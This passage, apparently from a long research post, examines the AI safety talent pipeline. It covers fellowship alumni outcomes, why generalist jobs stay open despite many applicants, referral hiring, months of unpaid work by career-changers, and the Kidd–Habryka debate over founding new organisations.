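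He also thought it was inefficient that more than a tenth of fellows went on to another fellowship. A commenter suggested, more charitably, that changing careers takes some people three months and others six.

Clay estimated that about 80% of the alumni were still working in AI safety. He produced this figure quickly, using AI tools and his own judgement, and when a reader asked how he had defined AI safety work, he replied that he had been "eyeballing it a bit". MATS (2026) gives the same percentage for its alumni from before 2025, which lends some support to Clay's estimate for MATS but not for the other eight programmes. Clay also estimated that 4.5% of the fellows, around 30 people, worked at the leading AI companies outside their safety teams.

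His argument depends on former research fellows filling a disproportionate share of non-research jobs. He believes they do, but the published results don't show which alumni do research and which do something else. Kairos and Constellation say, on anecdotal evidence, that research fellows rarely move into other roles. Both claims could be true. If 5% of 2,000 research fellows moved each year, that would be rare among fellows, but it would add 100 people to a non-research workforce of a few hundred. Someone could settle the matter by recording each person's job from the 647 profiles. Clay offers access to the data on request.

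It would be harder to find out whether the fellowships changed anybody's career. Thomas-Walters audited 17 talent programmes and found that none had published results for a comparison group. At MATS, 30% of the alumni who answered a survey said they would have taken part without a stipend, and people that keen might well have found their way into the field alone. She proposes comparing applicants who only just got in with those who only just missed:

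effect of the programme = average outcome just above the cut-off − average outcome just below it

Score differences near the cut-off are mostly noise, so applicants just above and just below it should be alike in everything except the fellowship. Her main outcome is whether a person works full-time on AI safety 18 months after the decision, which anyone can look up without a survey. Most programmes are too small to give a clear answer alone and would have to pool their data.

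The same comparison could test the filter Clay describes. The applicant he imagines, at the 94th percentile for research and the 99th for advocacy, is the sort of person who would be in the group that just missed admission. If many of that group went into advocacy or management and did well, he would be right that the fellowships turn away talent the field could use. If most of them got into another research fellowship a year later, the filter would matter less.

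### Programmes started since Clay's post

The main new programme is the Generator Residency, which Kairos and Constellation announced in April 2026. It brings generalists to Berkeley for three months to run their own projects under experienced mentors, and provides a stipend of $6,000 a month plus housing and travel. The first cohort had 27 residents. One became chief of staff to someone starting an organisation and spent more time on recruitment than on anything else. Another interviewed more than ten managers in AI safety and built a management course around their difficulties. Two organised an eight-day introduction to US policy for technical people.

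More than half of the residents worked on recruiting, training or placing other people. This focus makes sense if the field is short of people, but it is more useful to future field-builders than to future press officers.

Kairos and Constellation hope that most residents who want a job will have a full-time one within 12 months of the programme's end, which means by late August 2027. In its announcement of $50 million in new funding, Kairos called the first cohort successful but gave no placement figures for it. Kairos reported that around 80 people had taken full-time jobs at core AI safety organisations after its programmes. That total covers all its programmes since 2024 and doesn't separate generalists from researchers.

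Some research fellowships have added tracks for other kinds of work. On its *Autumn 2026* programme page, MATS announced its first track for founders and field-builders, to run from 28 September to 4 December 2026. MATS says on its *Founding and Field-Building* page that organisations are "increasingly bottlenecked by management and scaling", which is close to what Clay had said a year earlier. Constellation describes Astra as a programme for "emerging researchers", but fellows' advisers may specialise in field-building, and Żurek entered the field through the field-building track. ML4Good, which runs short introductory courses, has added one on governance for people who don't plan to become researchers. Kairos and Constellation list both MATS and Astra under research, so a count of whole programmes now misses some of the training for generalists.

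The new places are still few. A single round of SPAR takes nearly twenty times as many people as Generator's first cohort. SPAR is also adding a category of projects for generalists, and one Generator resident spent part of the summer looking for mentors to run them.

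## Why jobs stay open when hundreds apply

To show how employers favour former researchers, Clay describes two applicants for a senior job managing people. Applicant A set out to be a researcher, went through MATS and eventually became a research manager. Applicant B always wanted to manage, took an MBA at a competitive business school and managed people at a technology company before discovering AI safety in mid-career. Clay expects many employers to see A as more committed.

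### The case for hiring the researcher

The experienced hirer who disputed Clay's labels would also choose A, though not for A's commitment. The hirer had trained people like A to be adequate people managers, but saw no way to teach B enough about the technical work to set a team's priorities. The hirer also said that people managers at technology companies often have technical degrees rather than MBAs. A real employer would look for better candidates or find out more about these two.

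This hirer set a low bar for value alignment. A candidate only had to be someone who would put the team's mission first, and the hirer could hardly imagine a person who really cared about the mission failing to show it. At least four of the people they hired had seemed less committed to effective altruism than either A or B.

The hirer did admit that MATS helps, because employers know what it is and what doing well there looks like. Two or three of those four recruits might not have been hired if whoever read their applications hadn't recognised what made them stand out. So A does have the advantage Clay describes, but it comes more from a familiar credential than from a show of loyalty. A management programme that employers knew equally well could give B the same advantage.

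Other employers seem to set the bar higher. In their second round of interviews in 2026, Linnik and Ismaili heard from five people on the hiring side whose questions about values really tested familiarity with the community: which events candidates had attended, which programmes they had done and whether they knew the vocabulary. These accounts suggest the hirer was wrong to guess that the importance of value alignment was mostly a myth that the community kept alive.

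A former civil servant, now a mathematics researcher, agreed with the hirer about training. The writer argued that an organisation can teach a technical person leadership on the job, by giving them steadily larger things to lead and making sure they respond to feedback. Teaching mathematics to a leader who has none could take five years of full-time study. The writer had once taught such a course at an effective altruism organisation, and every student dropped out, though that is only one class. The writer also said that 90% of people have no maths A-level, but that figure describes the general population, not managers at technology companies.

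Clay replied "You've changed my mind" without saying on which point. He could accept the hirer's argument and keep most of his own, because the hirer's argument covers only jobs in which a manager must judge technical work. For a finance director, a campaigner or someone who briefs legislators, the same reasoning supports the opposite choice, since A would need years of training. One of Linnik and Ismaili's participants described operations teams whose staff had no operations background and made decisions as researchers would, so the organisation had to correct their work and retrain them.

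Employers disagree about how much research knowledge even research managers need. One participant thought a strong project manager without it would struggle, while another thought such a person could learn enough in weeks and that seniority mattered more.

### Hard and soft operations

In *80,000 Hours says we need more people*, Nick (2026) asked why organisations with money and urgent problems don't create more jobs, when every vacancy on the 80,000 Hours job board seems to attract hundreds of applicants with excellent credentials. Conor Barnes, who manages the job board, gave two reasons. Many impressive applicants lack the particular skills for the job or knowledge of the field's ideas, organisations and disagreements. And organisations often can't manage more people, even when they have the money to pay them.

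Nick replied that an employer with 300 good applicants picks whoever will need the least supervision, as in any competitive market. During the pandemic, technology companies that urgently needed staff hired fast and trained people who didn't quite fit. Nick also asked why, if management is the constraint, funders don't spend more on middle managers and training. The technology example is awkward because many of those companies laid people off in 2022 and 2023, but the question about managers is a good one. An organisation that can't take on recruits because nobody can manage them has the shortage Clay described.

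Barnes's point about context is also the main explanation in *AI Safety's Biggest Talent Gap Isn't Researchers. It's Generalists*, Kairos and Constellation's April 2026 post by Topaz, agucova and Bates. The post divides operations into "hard ops" and "soft ops". Hard ops are the finance, legal and personnel jobs that experienced outsiders can usually do. Soft ops jobs, such as managing programmes and finding talent, depend less on professional background and more on someone's own understanding of the field, because the work involves spotting opportunities an outsider would miss.

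This would explain how one organisation could receive 670 applications for a special projects job, as Linnik and Ismaili report, and still find it hard to choose. A programme manager from another industry might read the advertisement and see a job they have done for ten years, while the employer wants someone who can tell which of five proposed programmes is worth running.

This explanation holds only if the work needs as much context as employers ask for. If it needs less, employers create part of the shortage themselves. Linnik and Ismaili's evidence is mixed on how many of the field's practices require special knowledge and how many are ordinary office work.

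Employers also disagree about how many applicants are any good. Topaz and colleagues put the number who meet the basic requirements at zero to five per vacancy, but one hiring manager told Linnik and Ismaili that they routinely found at least 20 who looked ready for the next stage. Part of the difference may be that employers count at different stages of hiring. One organisation found that people with impressive operations CVs did surprisingly badly in work trials, while someone with a less obvious background excelled. A recruiter had met applicants who couldn't discuss the experience listed on their CVs, a problem that AI-written applications have made worse.

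### The cost of a bad hire

A reader of Clay's post suggested an operations fellowship that would select people centrally and place them in entry-level work at different organisations. The same reader said employers might refuse because poor operations work can do an organisation real damage, while poor research mostly wastes a mentor's time unless it reveals something dangerous. For example, if a trainee gets a colleague's visa application wrong, the colleague may have to leave the country.

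Untested juniors therefore can't get important operations jobs, and Topaz and colleagues think they have nowhere else to prove themselves. A few years ago they could start their own projects, but the field now has more institutions and established networks, which make this harder for unknown people. Hiring a junior is also riskier when an organisation has no written procedures for them to follow. One of Linnik and Ismaili's participants worked at a six-year-old organisation that had no record of how it had made its decisions, and had to track down former staff to reconstruct them.

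Employers are cautious about senior people too. Seven of the professionals Linnik and Ismaili interviewed described conservative hiring, including an open preference for leaving a post empty over risking a bad hire. One went through eight stages in eight months for a job managing a small team, including two work tests totalling eight hours and then a work trial.

These employers are cautious because they fear a bad hire, and the Rethink Priorities survey didn't cover the harm a bad hire does. Leaders in the survey put the loss from an empty post at about three times the loss from settling for their second choice. Their caution looks excessive by that comparison, but a second choice is still someone the employer would be happy to hire.

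Long applications take up the time of people who aren't hired. Linnik and Ismaili calculate that if 500 people each spend four hours on an application, they spend 2,000 hours in total, and only four of those hours lead to a job. Anaeli V., a commenter under Nick's post, argued that the best applicants would hardly be worse if only a tenth as many people applied.

Whether that is right depends on how accurately employers judge people. Suppose that ability is normally distributed among applicants, and that an employer's scores have a correlation of *r* with later performance. The employer hires the top scorer, so:

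expected performance of the hire = *r* × average highest score among *n* applicants

The highest score among 500 applicants averages 3.04 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 2.25 among 50. An employer with perfect judgement would therefore lose 0.79 standard deviations by considering only a random tenth of the 500, which is a large loss. If the employer's judgement has a correlation of 0.3 with applicants' quality, the loss is only 0.24. If employers are as poor at reading CVs as the surprises in work trials suggest, Anaeli V. is nearly right. And if the best candidates have demanding jobs and abandon long applications, a longer process may produce worse hires.

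### Hiring by referral

Many employers avoid the problem by asking people they trust. In Linnik and Ismaili's first interviews, four participants said generalists are most commonly hired through personal connections, and all but one of the rest implied it.

Ben West, who wants to hire generalists, explained why such jobs stay open in a comment on Marais's June 2026 post, *Experience of a 'generalist' transitioning into AI safety in 2026*. He had considered asking for a "senior" person, but that word selects for years of experience as well as skill. An advertisement for anyone who can do a certain task tends to select for self-confidence. Asking only for people who have already done it leaves out those who could learn. If he relies on trusted contacts, they will apply his standard roughly as he would, but he acknowledges that he then doesn't hire from outside his circle.

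Hiring through referrals may be right for each employer but can still hurt the field, because the person hired often leaves a vacancy at another organisation. Mark Aiken, another commenter, compared the result to musical chairs, with the same people moving between the same organisations.

Employers have other ways to see someone's work before hiring them. The organiser of some educational programmes reported finding many of their best staff by watching which volunteers got things done. Aiken suggested short contracts, for example to write a communications strategy or streamline recruitment, so that both sides would know whether they wanted to continue. Contracts seem fairer than volunteering because people are paid for them, though someone still has to define the task and supervise it.

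### How long outsiders need

*A proposed strategy to attract competent, experienced talent* argues that mid-career professionals could learn enough about AI safety from perhaps a week's reading and a weekend workshop. Its model is Praxis, an event run by two Generator residents. They used competition results to find the best debaters of the past decade, invited them directly and gave them some reading and two days of talks. The organisers are now helping interested attendees apply for jobs and programmes. The short format suits people who wouldn't leave a good job for a three-month fellowship with nothing certain after it.

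One commenter was sceptical, except perhaps about operations staff, who could start with the basics and learn the rest on the job. The commenter also thought that people need help understanding how others in the field see the world, and that some obstacles usefully select for commitment. The commenter worried that brilliant debaters might persuade everyone to follow the wrong strategy.

Several of Linnik and Ismaili's participants agreed that weeks were enough to prepare for most generalist jobs. One described a senior professional with no experience of AI safety who took a job dealing with outside institutions and was soon very effective. This is an employer's account of one success, and nobody has counted how many similar hires failed. The claim that weeks are enough surprised a reader who runs a career bootcamp for experienced professionals and would have been glad to believe it.

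Some of this disagreement arises because people have different jobs in mind. DW11, a communications worker who commented under Marais's post, pointed out that a grantmaker needs to judge whether a line of research could work, but a press officer only needs to understand it well enough to explain it. DW11 also distinguished knowing the context from alignment, which is a matter of belief. Speaking of their own job, DW11 said that someone can know a product, its purpose and everyone involved and still leave for a better offer. More reading won't change that, but a long history in the community may be decent evidence of who will stay.

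Topaz and colleagues insist on context, but they also say that motivated juniors can acquire skills relatively quickly, and their residency gives juniors three months to do so. An experienced manager could presumably learn about the field in the same time. On that evidence, employers who turn down good outsiders for lack of context are often refusing to pay for a few months of learning.

### Months of unpaid work

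At present this burden falls on outsiders. Emily Marais, a freelance web designer, spent six months treating her paid work as a side project. She redesigned the events page of one AI safety website and rebuilt another without pay, took courses, went to conferences and followed career advisers' advice. By June 2026 she had promising leads but no contract. People had repeatedly told her to write in public to show her commitment, but she thought this was a poor use of time for an operations specialist, for example. West shared her doubts and would rather see candidates demonstrate success in the work they want to do.

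Most of the 18 professionals in Linnik and Ismaili's second round reported spending hundreds of hours on courses, conferences and applications. Nine said they didn't know which signals employers wanted, and seven had felt they couldn't keep going. Most of the 18 came forward after reading the first article about the problem, so people who moved into the field easily are probably missing.

Some employers also misjudge what outsiders bring. A public-health worker with more than 20 years' experience, mostly in government, had heard from several people that former government employees were too rigid for AI safety. Yet MATS's interviewees had complained that candidates didn't understand government.

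DW11 concluded from Marais's account that demand for generalists can't be huge if people have to work unpaid for months to get a job. DW11 thought the field sounded more like publishing, and that people should at least say it lacks *highly skilled* generalists. Cathy Bogaart, who has more than 20 years' experience in communications and has worked for AI safety organisations, hadn't seen the shortage either.

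DW11 is right about the slogan, because employers who are desperate for a kind of worker usually raise pay or lower their requirements, and there is little sign here of either. The objection doesn't rule out a narrower shortage, though. Employers who can't tell good candidates from bad ones may leave jobs open while good candidates go without work. *A complete overview of our AI safety talent pipelines* calls this "an employment marketplace failure". In that case, better ways of testing applicants would help, but having more applicants wouldn't help much.

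Unpaid work also selects for people who can afford it. Karen Maria Alston, who was trying to make the same move, wrote that one of her mentors was leaving the field because she needed an income. Marais wondered whether some of this selection was appropriate, since the field depends on a small number of donors and its jobs may not be secure.

### The case for founders

Five of the 18 professionals had stopped waiting for a job and started something of their own, and three more were considering it. Ryan Kidd wants many more people to do this. In *AI safety undervalues founders* (November 2025), he argues that status, pay and access to offices and advisers all favour research, so potential founders become researchers or leave. He blames the field's academic origins, podcasts that mostly feature researchers, and funders who have sometimes deliberately slowed new organisations. He acknowledges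 that some of his claims are "hot takes" and that, as a founder, he has an obvious conflict of interest.

Kidd wants the field to grow 10 to 100 times larger in eight years. He estimates the number of employed researchers is growing by 25% a year, which would make it about six times larger in that time. Tenfold growth would require 33% a year, and hundredfold growth 78%. Existing organisations can't hire that many people, he argues, so someone has to found new ones.

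Kidd's claim about status is open to doubt. The hirer who commented on Clay's post thought that leadership and strategy probably had the highest status in AI safety, and that management and communications had too little. Kidd also points out that many successful founders, including those of Redwood Research and METR, do a lot of research. He takes this as a sign that the field rewards research, but it may equally be that founding such an organisation requires it.

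Oliver Habryka of Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the forum LessWrong, takes the second view. He agrees that many more people should found organisations. But a charity may not find out for years that its work is useless, whereas a company would soon run out of customers. A charity's founder therefore needs a strategic understanding of the problem, which Habryka thinks people develop and demonstrate by writing in public or by working for a long time under someone who does. Without that understanding, he expects young founders to drift into selling training environments to AI companies, which he suspects makes things worse. He thinks MATS itself suffers because almost none of its staff are great researchers.

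Kidd agreed that founders should publish their plans for criticism, but disagreed that they all need to produce original research. He knew of only two companies of the kind Habryka feared that had come out of AI safety, compared with about 150 organisations that promoted it. Habryka replied that this kind of business had only recently become profitable and offered to bet that many more would appear within a year or two.

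Kidd and Habryka also disagree about growth. Kidd believes a larger field can keep its standards by being strict about grants and advanced programmes. Habryka replies that rejected people stay around, come to resent the selectors, learn to imitate whatever the selectors reward and press for lower standards, as he thinks has happened at elite universities. Kidd had felt little such pressure at MATS, where he believed standards had risen with every programme. The falling acceptance rate doesn't settle this, because Habryka's theory predicts it too.

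In the same discussion, Habryka gave a reason for the skew Clay noticed. A programme that tries to get its fellows hired will mostly train the kinds of staff that large organisations want in large numbers, even if the field needs executives more. The skew could arise this way even if nobody looked down on managers.

Another commenter, Cleo, argued that founders in AI safety should be cautious because a harmful organisation could do unlimited damage, whereas an investor can lose only the money invested. Kidd thought most new organisations could do little harm, apart from a new frontier AI company or a "toxic advocacy org". He and Habryka still disagree widely about how much good they will do. Habryka proposed that they bet on the new organisations Kidd finds most promising and let a small panel of people they both trust judge the results in five years.
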